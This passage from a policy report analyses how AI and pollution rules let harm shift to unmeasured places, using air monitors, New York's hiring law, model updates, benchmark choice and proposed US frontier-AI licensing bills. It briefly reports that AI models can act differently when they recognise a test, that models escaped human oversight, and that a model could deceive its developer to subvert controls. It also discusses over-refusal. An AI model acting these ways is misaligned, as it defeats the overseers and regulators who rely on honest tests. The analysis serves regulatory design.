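But distillation can change this calculation. If the company sells a smaller model that it trained on the large one's outputs, and the smaller model earns €199 million a month from the same customers, keeping the large model internal loses the company only €1 million a month. Avoiding the €10 million would then cover ten months of that loss. The incentive to keep the large model internal is also larger if the rules could stop a release altogether, and smaller in California, where some duties also apply to internal use.

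Companies have other reasons to hold models back. A large model may be too expensive to run for millions of users, competitors can learn from a public model's answers, and testing takes time. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, long before any of these laws applied, so a seven-month gap is not evidence of displacement.

Anthropic said it limited access to its Mythos model because the model's hacking ability made general release too dangerous. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU* notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes staged access and vetted users among its suggested safety measures. A regulator may therefore want a company to hold a model back.

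It also delayed regulators' access to the model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission spent months asking to examine Mythos before Anthropic agreed in June. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a Commission spokesperson had said the AI Office would ensure access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August.

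The documented conduct fits the prediction but doesn't confirm it. In 2026 companies had stronger models than the ones they sold, and one of those stronger models harmed an outside organisation. But nobody has shown that a rule caused a company to keep a model in internal use for longer. To find out, researchers would need to know when staff began using each model and when it was released, for several years before and after the rules. Companies seldom publish when staff began using a model.

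### Employers who decide for themselves

New York City's law on hiring tools, Local Law 144, provides the best evidence on what happens when companies judge whether a rule covers them. The law, enforced since 5 July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless they have arranged a bias audit, published a summary of it and notified applicants. It covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's score alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or letting it overrule human conclusions.

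If software rejects applicants automatically, an employer can hardly misjudge by accident whether the law applies. But if a recruiter looks at the software's score along with a CV, the employer can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. An applicant who sees no audit on the employer's website can't know whether the employer uses no such tool, uses one it considers exempt, or is breaking the law.

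For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 of them, or 4.6%, and notices to applicants from 13. The title refers to the fact that a missing audit doesn't prove an employer broke the law. Nearly all the audits reported ratios between groups' selection rates above 0.8, the usual warning level for discrimination in US employment law. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided they didn't need to publish.

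Officials did little better than applicants. The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

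According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had the most trouble when employers neither disclosed that they used AI nor posted an audit. In effect, the department relied on employers to identify themselves once they had decided that the law covered them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

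None of this measures displacement. Some of the 17 possible violations may be plain non-compliance. An employer that has always let recruiters make the final decision didn't change anything to escape the law, so any bias in its tool is residual. But an employer that added a recruiter to approve the tool's rankings after 2023 would be using the human-reviewer tactic that Yew and colleagues describe. Researchers could look for this by asking employers how they used their tools before and after the law, but neither a published audit nor the lack of one can show it.

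## To times and conditions that are not checked

New York's hiring law depends on employers to decide whether it covers them. Even when a rule clearly covers a company, the authority may check only at certain times or under certain conditions. A company that knows when and how it will be checked can behave well then and as usual the rest of the time. The best evidence comes from air pollution, because satellites kept measuring it on days when the official monitors were off.

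### Clean air every sixth day

The EPA judges a county's particulate pollution from monitors on the ground. Most of them used to collect dust on a filter that a technician had to fetch and a laboratory had to weigh. Running such a monitor every day cost about $41,000 a year, nearly twice as much as running it every sixth day. From 2001 to 2013, 42% of the monitors ran every sixth day, and the EPA published the dates on its website before each year began.

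Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared the air on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites that are monitored every sixth day. The data came from a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning and records how much particles in the air dim the sunlight. The air was 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days, about the same as the average difference between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was flat across the five unmonitored days and dipped on the monitored day.

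Few other causes could produce this pattern. A six-day cycle falls on every weekday equally often, and the weather doesn't follow one. Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. Nobody had a reason to create a gap in either place. Agencies permanently closed 490 of the six-day sites during the study, and the gap of about 2.1% around those sites disappeared after they closed.

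The gap was over 7% after months when the county's average was above the annual limit, and almost zero after clean months. Suppose the limit is 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and the air measures 14.5 on the one monitored day in six and is 7% dirtier, or about 15.5, on the other five. The true average is (14.5 + 5 × 15.5) ÷ 6, or about 15.3, so the county passes when it should fail. This is only an illustration, because the satellite's index doesn't convert exactly into micrograms.

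Zou found little sign that factories saved their dirtiest work for unmonitored days. When a monitor closed, pollution rose on what had been the monitored days and hardly changed on the others. People seem to have cut pollution for the monitor without making up for it later. This isn't displacement, because unmeasured pollution didn't rise, and the air was probably slightly cleaner overall than it would have been with no monitor. The harm comes from the false reading, since a county that wrongly passes doesn't have to make its factories cut emissions.

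Zou doubts that factories coordinated this, because they don't usually have the previous month's readings. Local governments do, and they can lose federal highway money if a county keeps failing. Many of them issue "Action Day" warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy when the air is bad. From 2004 to 2013, a warning was 10% more likely to start on a monitored day. But that is only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so warnings probably explain a small part of the gap.

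Industry may explain some of the rest. Counties with many wood-products workers were more likely to have large gaps. Wood plants run at about 60% of capacity and can shift work from one day to another, while coal power stations often run around the clock. This is a correlation, and the study did not observe any plant changing its schedule.

### Missing readings

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) used newer data and also found dirtier air when monitors were off, but its results match Zou's poorly.

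| How often the site records | Zou, 2001–2013 | Inspector General, 2014–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Every sixth day | 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days | Inconclusive |
| Every third day | Less than 0.3%, which could be chance | 9% dirtier when off |
| Every day | No gap on the six-day calendar | 4% dirtier when off |

Zou's estimates are more reliable than those of the Inspector General's office, which compared averages without adjusting for season or weather or excluding wildfires. The office acknowledges that these simplifications may make its figures inaccurate. Its pollution estimates also came from a model that relied partly on ground monitors, so days with and without a reading could look different for reasons unrelated to pollution.

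Its comparison of individual sites is harder to dismiss. Of 423 sites that did not record daily, 151 (35.70%) had significantly worse air on unmonitored days, and only 17 had significantly better air. Among 609 daily sites, the corresponding numbers were 22 and 24, about what one would expect if nobody was responding to the schedule. If the EPA counted the unmonitored days, 31 sites that now meet the limit would exceed it.

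The office cautioned that its results "do not indicate malicious behavior at any specific site". The EPA replied that its own analyses, which it did not share with the office, did not support the findings. But it had stopped posting the calendar publicly in December 2024.

A daily site is scheduled to take a reading every day, so any day without one counts as missing. The local agencies that run the monitors generally have to supply only 75% of scheduled readings, so an agency that expects bad air could schedule maintenance for that day. In 2022 EPA staff checked for this and found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites and 36 of 1,536 ozone sites were missing a larger share of readings on highly polluted days than on other days. The network as a whole showed no such pattern.

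This evidence is weaker than Zou's. Equipment may simply fail more often during a wildfire or a heatwave, and the EPA Office of Inspector General found no agency that had misused the codes for explaining missing data. But an agency that did so would be unlikely to get caught. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's agency, the EPA examined about 20 data points, while the agency files an estimated 446,000 for fine particles alone in the three years an audit covers.

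Live monitoring data can let a company time its emissions even more precisely. In 2017 Texas gave a company readings from a nearby monitor every five minutes, and a national news organisation reported allegations that the company used them to adjust its emissions and keep the monitor's readings low. Oklahoma withdrew similar access from another of the company's plants after receiving a similar allegation.

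Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known unlawful case. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes software in about 590,000 American vehicles that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software broke US law, and in 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test.

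### One assessment for a changing system

Where the law allows it, a company can pass a test without cheating and then change the product. This is easy with AI because a provider that runs a model on its own servers can alter it at any time without customers noticing.

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require providers of systems for sensitive uses to carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers do this assessment themselves for most of these uses. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128*,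 part of the Act's preamble, gives a new operating system as an example. Changes in a system that keeps learning after it is sold don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified and assessed them in advance.

Without this exception, a hospital tool that learns from new patients every month might need twelve assessments a year. But the provider writes the plan and usually assesses it too, so it has a reason to make the plan broad. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the Commission has not yet said whether a system's gradual drift counts as foreseen if the provider knew how far the system could drift but not in which direction.

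In a worked example in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), fine-tuning cuts the rate at which a model recommends urgent care from 29.0% to 10.8%. Whether this requires a new assessment is a legal judgement, because the Act sets no numerical threshold. Providers must also declare their system's accuracy, but *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't prescribe how to measure it. An accuracy figure for one version may not be true of the next.

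*Update Opacity* (2026) describes how the Act combines the assessment with monitoring after sale, which should catch some of the harm that a later change causes. But the provider does that monitoring, and a provider that planned a risky change has little reason to look hard for its effects.

Companies could respond by passing the assessment with cautious settings and loosening them later under a broad plan. They could also delay a safety improvement that would count as substantial, much as the Omnibus gives them a reason not to change older systems. Both are predictions, since the duties have not begun.

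*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for new evaluations of models with systemic risk when certain changes pass a threshold, such as an increase in the computing used to run the model. American rules rely mostly on pre-release checks and scheduled reviews. Under *Article 111* of the AI Act, providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so they may prefer an updated model to count as the old one.

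A rule that requires new tests only after a large change can miss a series of small ones. Suppose a company must retest a model whenever its success rate on a dangerous task rises by more than 5 percentage points from one version to the next. Six updates that each add 4 points would raise the rate by 24 points without a retest. Such a rule also depends on the company noticing the change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' own safety policies, criticises one company's promise to retest when a model gains "meaningful new capabilities", because the jump may already be too large for the company's safeguards by the time anyone notices it. The same policy lets the company skip steps of its risk assessment where it considers an earlier one "still appropriate".

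### What outsiders can see of an update

Zou could detect the gap in air quality because the satellite didn't depend on the monitors. Outsiders have no equivalent for AI services. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models, using public documents and the companies' standard interfaces.

| What the company does | Companies out of nine |
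|---|---|
| Publishes release notes | 8 |
| Publishes safety test figures | 7 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Names the exact version it tested | 1 (Anthropic, in part) |
| Lets outsiders confirm that customers get the version it tested | 0 |

A model's name is a poor guide to which version a customer is using. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over nineteen months. Seven of the nine companies also run a public chatbot, and none of the seven discloses which dated version its chatbot uses. Someone who tests the paid service for developers therefore can't be sure that the result applies to the chatbot.

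Independent testing could fill the gap, but six of the nine companies have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere, which scored second-highest for disclosure, bans it explicitly.

Abraham and Bucknall measured what companies disclose and did not check whether any update made a model less safe. Many updates make models safer, and companies update models to improve them or cut costs whether or not a law applies. Most harm from a bad update is therefore residual. It would be displacement if a company held back a risky change during an assessment and released it once nobody was checking, but nobody seems to have documented a company doing this.

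### When the company picks the test

A rule that requires a company to test its model without specifying the test lets the company choose the conditions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much this choice matters. They ran five well-known safety benchmarks, each with its own harmful requests and scoring method, on 13 models that anyone can download. They then scored each model's answers by all five methods, so that any difference came from the scoring alone.

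| Method used to score the same answers | Answers scored unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

The methods disagree because they define harm differently. ForbiddenQuestions counts almost any answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench counts only answers that contain specific harmful details. Neither definition is simply wrong, but a company that could choose would prefer JailbreakBench's because it counts fewer answers as unsafe.

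The choice also affects comparisons between models. Once Khan and Hadfield-Menell dropped the ForbiddenQuestions method, the safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank under every combination of requests and scoring. Models in the middle changed rank, and one model adapted for finance moved nine places out of 13. Benchmark results largely agreed on concrete harms such as fraud, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate, so rules on those three subjects would leave the most room for choice.

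Choosing a lenient test doesn't by itself move harm, though it can let a company leave harm in place. The company would displace harm if it then took staff off the problems the test ignores, as a teacher who earns a bonus for students' basic skills might neglect their curiosity. The study doesn't show that any company chose a test for this reason.

Tests also cover only some of the ways people use a model. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark that generates new harmful requests automatically, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 perfect scores, but only because filters blocked the requests before they reached the models. The scores are accurate for customers whose requests go through those filters, but they don't show how the models would respond without them. Filters also differ between services that offer the same model. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's Azure service applies default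 filters to OpenAI models that OpenAI's own developer service does not apply. Most models in AIR-BENCH Live also did slightly worse when the requests were not in English. The score for Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Once a test is public, its questions can end up in a model's training data, by design or by accident, and the model may then improve on those questions but not on others. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of 373 studies, concludes that scores can rise while the property they are meant to measure remains uncertain. New questions help with this. Those in AIR-BENCH Live were at least as difficult for models as the original set, and substantially more difficult for some. This could be because the models had learned the old questions, or because the new ones are harder in themselves.

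### Good scores and ordinary use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two studies in which test results did not predict how models behaved in use. In one, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks. In the other, models with strong benchmark results gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real medical interactions.

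*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) finds the same pattern for usefulness. Systems that do well on tests often disappoint in schools, hospitals and software teams, partly because the tests measure short-term performance rather than lasting learning. Another difficulty is that users change what they do. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew within a day of its 2016 launch after users got it to post abuse. No test before release could have covered everything those users would try.

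If a company made its chatbot warmer because customers prefer it, with no rule involved, the extra errors would be residual harm. But the warmth study also shows that a company could move harm to where a rule does not measure it while hiding very little. It could pass a safety benchmark, make the model friendlier the following week, and pass the same benchmark again, while its users received worse medical advice.

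## How to find the gaps in an AI rule before it is passed

A drafter can often spot openings for displacement in a rule's text before any company has responded to it. Eight features recur in the cases from pollution control and AI.

| Feature of the rule | What a drafter should ask | Strength of the evidence | Earlier cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stand-in measure | Could the figure improve while the harm stays the same or grows? | Observed effect of companies' own standards; prediction for AI laws | Over-refusal |
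| A cheap alternative that the rule doesn't cover | What is the cheapest lawful way to comply, and where does the harm go? | Observed effect, the strongest of the eight | Ship scrubbers; factories near monitors; age checks on pornography sites |
| A sharp threshold | What would a company just above the line have to change to fall below it? | Observed conduct in other fields; prediction for AI | French firms with 49 workers; light trucks |
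| Duties triggered by one event | Who is at risk before the event, and who after it? | Prediction, with some conduct that fits | Internal models |
| Duties on one company only | What would the other companies in the chain stop doing? | Prediction, from models that disagree | Makers and adapters |
| Classification by the company itself | Who would notice if a company wrongly decided that it was exempt? | Observed conduct | New York's hiring law |
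| Predictable checks | Does the company know when and how the authority will check? | Observed effect on the readings, but no measured displacement | Six-day air monitors |
| Neighbouring harms that belong to another agency | Which authority would have to deal with the harm, and has anyone told it? | Observed effect for the shift itself; the role of divided responsibility is an inference | Factory waste in rivers |

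The second feature matters most, because the others cause little harm without it. For example, Europe's carbon price shifted few emissions abroad, probably because moving cost companies more than complying. A drafter who finds a sharp threshold should therefore work out what it would cost a company to get under it before designing a fix.

Almost every rule has several of these features, so the table produces many false alarms. It also can't show how much harm would move. Governments have four main methods for estimating this, and all four have a track record.

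### Listing the risks a rule creates

Graham and Wiener set out the first method in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a book of case studies on health and environmental policy. They use "target risk" for the harm a policy is meant to reduce and "countervailing risk" for any harm the policy increases. They sort countervailing risks by whether they are the same kind of harm as the target risk and whether they fall on the same people.

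| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of harm | Risk offset: a teenager leaves one companion chatbot for another | Risk transfer: a company's unregulated plants release more dust over other towns |
| Different kind of harm | Risk substitution: a user gets no medical advice instead of bad advice | Risk transformation: sulphur in coastal air becomes acid in the sea |

An analyst looks for an entry in each of the four boxes and compares it with the target risk on how likely each harm is, how many people it affects, how serious it is, when it happens, who bears it and how certain the estimates are. Finally, the analyst looks for an option that reduces both risks, which Graham and Wiener call a risk-superior move. Low-sulphur fuel is arguably one for ships.

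The boxes in the right-hand column are the most useful because the people in them are usually absent when officials write the rule. Graham and Wiener give this absence as one reason governments overlook countervailing risks.

Rule makers still have to decide what to do about each risk they list. The International Maritime Organization knew that scrubbers would discharge dirty water, since it wrote criteria for the discharge, but it let ships use scrubbers anyway.

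The method can also stop good rules. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most products containing asbestos. A federal court threw out most of the ban two years later, partly because the agency had not properly assessed the dangers of the materials that would replace asbestos. The EPA didn't ban chrysotile, the last type of asbestos still in use in the United States, until 2024. *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (Rascoff and Revesz, 2002) argues that analysts who look only for countervailing risks will bias every decision against regulation, because rules also have unplanned benefits. A balanced list would therefore also have boxes for these benefits.

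### Assessments that must count side effects

Graham later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. In 2003 the office issued guidance, Circular A-4, which tells agencies to consider important countervailing risks and unplanned benefits when they estimate what a major rule will do. One of its examples of a countervailing risk is lighter, less safe vehicles under stricter fuel-economy standards.

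The European Commission has a similar procedure. Officials define the problem, describe what would happen without new rules, estimate the economic, social and environmental effects of several options, and say how they will monitor the result. An internal board reviews the work before the Commission proposes a law.

An impact assessment covers only the draft that officials had at the time. The European Commission assessed the AI Act for its April 2021 proposal, which had no chapter on general-purpose models. Negotiators agreed on that chapter, including the threshold of 10^25 operations, at the end of 2023 without a new impact assessment. So nobody formally examined how companies might respond to the threshold before it became law.

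Exemptions are another weakness. US agencies must normally publish an environmental impact statement, which covers air, water and land together, before a major action. In 1974 Congress exempted everything the EPA does under the Clean Air Act, including the rules that led factories to put more waste into rivers.

Even a well-informed agency can underrate a harm close to the one it is regulating. From 1995 federal law required petrol sold in the smoggiest US cities to contain oxygen, so that it would burn more cleanly. Most refiners added a compound called MTBE, which dissolves easily in water and spreads fast through soil when a tank leaks. Researchers in Maine had described contaminated wells in 1986. By 1999 an expert panel convened by the EPA reported that MTBE was detectable in 5% to 10% of drinking water supplies in areas that used a lot of such petrol. Some of that contamination was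 left over from earlier use, because refiners had been adding MTBE to raise octane since 1979. A drafter who had asked the officials responsible for leaking tanks about the requirement might have learned of the problem in time.

Forecasts of a rule's intended effect are also often wrong. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecasts with results for 28 regulations. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated only three. Their estimates of the cost per unit of pollution removed were often about right, and many of the errors came from misjudging how much the rule would achieve. A forecast of side effects also starts from an estimate of how much the rule will achieve, so it will probably be even less accurate.

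### A formula for industries that might leave

The EU needed a way to choose which industries get free carbon allowances. Its formula for the years from 2021 multiplies two numbers:

leakage indicator = trade intensity × emissions intensity

Trade intensity is imports plus exports, divided by the industry's European sales plus imports. Emissions intensity is the kilograms of carbon dioxide released per euro of value the industry adds, including carbon dioxide from the electricity it buys. An industry goes on the list if the two multiplied together come to more than 0.2. An industry between 0.15 and 0.2 can ask officials to review its case.

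Suppose an industry sells €95 billion of goods, including €20 billion of exports, while imports come to €30 billion. Its trade intensity is 50 ÷ 125, or 0.4. If it releases 0.6 kilograms for each euro of value, the indicator is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, and the industry is on the list.

Multiplying the two numbers is an improvement on the rule before 2021, when a high figure on either one was enough. An industry with a trade intensity above 30% qualified even if its carbon costs were trivial. The old calculation also assumed a carbon price of €30 a tonne, when the real price was often below €10.

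Martin, Muûls and colleagues (2014) tested that earlier rule in *On the Empirical Content of Carbon Leakage Criteria in the EU ETS*. They interviewed almost 400 managers at regulated companies in six countries about how likely their companies were to cut production or move because of carbon prices. Managers at companies with high emissions were more likely to say theirs would, but overall trade intensity made no clear difference. Most of the free allowances went to industries that had qualified through trade. Trade figures measure how much already crosses a border, and they are poor predictors of how much more would cross if costs rose.

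The 2021 change cut the list from about 175 industries to 63, but those 63 still account for more than 90% of industrial emissions in the system, so the list doesn't help officials concentrate on the industries most at risk. Industries also have a strong financial incentive to get onto it.

A drafter of an AI rule could copy this structure, replacing trade intensity with the share of people who already use services outside the rule, and emissions intensity with the cost of complying relative to revenue. For the US age-check laws, lawmakers would have known from the first number that about half of the viewing was on sites the laws might not reach. They could not have used it to predict how many users would switch, for the reason Martin and colleagues found. To estimate that, a regulator could run a small trial or ask users what they would do.

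### Paying people to get round the draft

The fourth method is to give the draft to a team of people who advise companies for a living and ask them to get round it lawfully. The team looks for workarounds that meet Yew and colleagues' definition of avoision and estimates how much harm each would move. The drafters then rewrite the text and the team tries again, because fixing one gap often creates another.

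In December 2017, while Congress was finishing a large US tax bill, a group of tax specialists published *The Games They Will Play*, a list of ways to exploit it. The bill capped the deduction for state and local taxes. The group warned that states could get round the cap by replacing income tax with a payroll tax on employers, or by giving tax credits for "charitable" gifts to the state. Congress passed the bill about two weeks later with the cap in it. New York adopted both workarounds in 2018, and the Treasury did not close the one based on gifts until 2019.

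The team had found gaps, but it had no power to delay the bill. It also couldn't know which workaround people would use most. Few employers in New York chose the payroll tax. Another workaround, taxing partnerships directly at the state level, spread to more than 30 states after the Treasury accepted it in 2020.

People asked to find gaps in a rule may later profit from them. In 2013 the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised large accountancy firms for lending staff to the Treasury to help write tax rules and then advising clients on how to use the same rules to pay less tax. It cited a KPMG brochure titled "Patent box: what's in it for you". The firms denied wrongdoing. Company lawyers who have left the industry, academics and officials from other agencies have less to gain, though they may know less about current practice.

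Nobody seems to have officially tested an AI law for gaps before passing it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* by Yew and colleagues came out in 2025, after the AI Act had entered into force.

### Counting before the rule starts

All four methods only predict where harm may move. To show that it did move, researchers need a count of the harm at its likely destination from before the rule, and they can rarely reconstruct one afterwards. Gibson could measure the rise in water pollution because factories had been reporting it for years. Nobody asked New York employers how they used hiring tools before July 2023, so nobody can now say how many changed their methods to escape the law.

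The count has to run for long enough, too. Suppose a service outside a planned rule causes about 100 harmful incidents a month, and chance alone typically moves the monthly count by about 10 either way. The rule then pushes the true figure to 110. The standard error of the difference between the average before and the average after is roughly

10 × √(1 ÷ months before + 1 ÷ months after)

With 12 months of data on each side of the rule, the standard error is 4.1. The rise of 10 is 2.4 times that, which is more than chance would usually produce. With only three months of data before the rule, the standard error is still 5.8 even after ten years of counting afterwards. The rise is then 1.7 times the standard error, which could plausibly be luck. More data after the rule can't make up for a short baseline. If incidents were already growing, researchers would also need a comparison group and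 probably a longer series.

Companies may start to respond when lawmakers announce a rule. A baseline that begins after the announcement can include some of the displaced harm, which makes the later rise look smaller. It is safest to start counting when a government first considers regulating, and the count should not depend on figures from the companies it might regulate.

Some of the counting would be easy. RefusalBench took 705 answers from each model for its main test, so a regulator could repeat it every month to build a record of over-refusal before any law limited dangerous answers. Pass rates for combined groups in hiring tools would take more work to collect, because the employers hold the data. The EU's duties for such tools begin in December 2027, which leaves time for one year of figures. Harm that leaves no public trace, such as distress among labellers who can't talk about their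 work, is harder to count. Anonymous yearly surveys at the same contractors might be the best available measure.

### Reading the MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Of the three frontier AI bills before Congress, it is the one that would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would examine the models. Hashim and colleagues summarise the bill's structure but not its definitions, so most of the gaps below may or may not exist, depending on the bill's wording.

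The structure already deals with several of the eight features. Because the government could block the model, a developer could not meet the main duty just by publishing a document, as it can under a disclosure law. Outside examiners make it harder for a company to choose a lenient test. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas and wanted the law to require every company to have them.

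The MONITOR Act would also leave stronger state laws in place, which limits leakage between the two levels of government. California, for example, could go on requiring large developers to assess the risks of internal use. By contrast, Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft from earlier in 2026, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. If a narrow federal law did that, harms that only the states had covered would immediately go unmeasured.

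**What counts as release.** If a rule requires approval before release, its definition of release determines who is protected. A narrow definition would leave out a model that only the developer's staff use. It might also leave out a preview for a few dozen business customers, or a large model that the developer only distils into smaller ones. The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before internal use. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition asked senators for more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally", and pointed to models that had escaped human oversight that summer.

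If the bill uses a compute threshold to define advanced models, its drafters have to decide which operations count toward it. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July 2026 version of the Act, since revised, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later "substantial modification". A developer that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later added 2 × 10^25 in one large retraining would cross the threshold. If it spread the same retraining over ten updates, none of them substantial, the official count would stay at 9 × 10^25. Counting all modifications, whatever their size, would close that gap.

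The same draft applied to any company that had trained such a model or "initiated training" of one, so the law would cover a developer from the first day of a training run. If the MONITOR Act defines developers this way, the regulator could at least know that an unreleased model exists.

As with the EU's conformity assessments, an approval has to specify which version of a model it covers and which later changes need a new approval. The verifiers also need a way to confirm that the version they examined is the one customers get.

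A licence that depended only on the risk of catastrophe would encourage over-refusal. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) partly avoids this. Its verifiers treat a catastrophic risk as acceptable only if a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh it, and a model that refuses ordinary biology questions has fewer benefits. The Act still doesn't count harm to the people who label the training data, which would remain a matter for labour authorities, often in other countries.

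### The queue for approval

A licensing system needs a rule for what happens when examiners miss their deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal for a federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate every frontier model before release. The office could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the office missed its deadline. The institute concludes that such a requirement is only as strong as the office's capacity.

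The MONITOR Act's regulator could block models, but it could also receive them faster than its verifiers can evaluate them. Suppose the verifiers can finish two evaluations a month and the law gives them two months for each model. If developers submit ten models in the same week, the verifiers will have finished four by the deadline. If approval is then automatic, the other six will be released unexamined, and a developer with a doubtful model has a reason to submit it in a busy week. If the models have to wait instead, the last decisions will come after five months, and developers will probably use their models in-house in the meantime.

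Private verifiers ease this problem because more of them can open when demand rises. But if developers choose and pay their own verifier, those known for quick approvals will attract the most business. The FRONTIER Act's drafters seem to have anticipated this. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on that bill, it would require that the Commerce Department be told who owns the verifiers, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether they were still independent of AI companies. A drafter would want Schiff's bill to include similar safeguards or have a regulator assign the verifiers.

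The same commentary describes a provision that would partly cover models in internal use. The FRONTIER Act would define a critical safety incident by four triggers, three of which require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its own developer to subvert controls, and loss of control of a model. If the definition covers unreleased models, a developer would have to report such events even for a model it kept in-house. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that terms like "critical safety incident" can take years to define. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later a "critical" incident still had no settled definition.

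Internal use looks like the most serious of these gaps, because the bill itself could prolong it. It is also one of the easiest to prepare for. Congress could ask the few frontier developers now for the dates when staff began using each recent model for ordinary work and when the public got access. Researchers could then check whether the average delay grew after the law took effect, for example from four months to nine, and investigate why. If developers begin recording the dates only when the law takes effect, nobody will know whether a nine-month delay is unusual.

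## Rule designs that leave less room, and what they cost

Pollution regulators have spent decades closing gaps of this kind, and AI laws have already copied some of their methods. Every method has drawbacks, so drafters also have to decide which gaps to leave open.

### One permit for air, water and land

European law once regulated a factory's air and water pollution separately and barely covered soil. According to the preamble to a 1996 EU directive, separate controls might encourage companies to shift pollution between air, water and soil. The directive therefore introduced a single permit for the whole site.

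Its successor, the Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010, covers about 52,000 of the largest industrial sites. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Industrial Emissions Directive (IED)* (2020), each permit deals with air, water, soil, waste, noise, smells, accidents and cleaning up the site when it closes. Experts from governments, industry and environmental groups agree on the best affordable techniques for each industry and the range of emissions a plant using them should achieve. National authorities set each plant's limits from that range. They must also limit any other pollutant the plant is likely to release in significant amounts, considering whether it could move between air, water and soil.

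Air emissions fell fairly steadily in the decade before the evaluation. The European Commission is confident that the directive contributed, though earlier laws and changes of fuel may have too. The evidence on water is weaker. Factories cut their direct releases into water, especially of heavy metals, but the amount they sent to waste water treatment plants hardly changed. The law on urban treatment plants mainly covers household sewage, so some industrial chemicals probably pass through. This outlet was still fairly open more than twenty years after the first integrated permits, though the flow through it didn't grow, so this isn't displacement.

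These trends can't show whether a single permit moves less pollution than separate rules would, because Europe has no obvious group of large plants that stayed under separate rules.

The permits are also less strict and complete than they sound. Most authorities set limits at the laxest end of the range, and only about 15% of the sampled limits were stricter. Of roughly 780 iron, steel and glass plants, 82 had permission to exceed the range. The permits cannot limit carbon dioxide from plants in the emissions trading system. About three quarters of the people and organisations consulted thought the experts considered shifts of pollution between media at least sometimes, but only a quarter thought they usually did.

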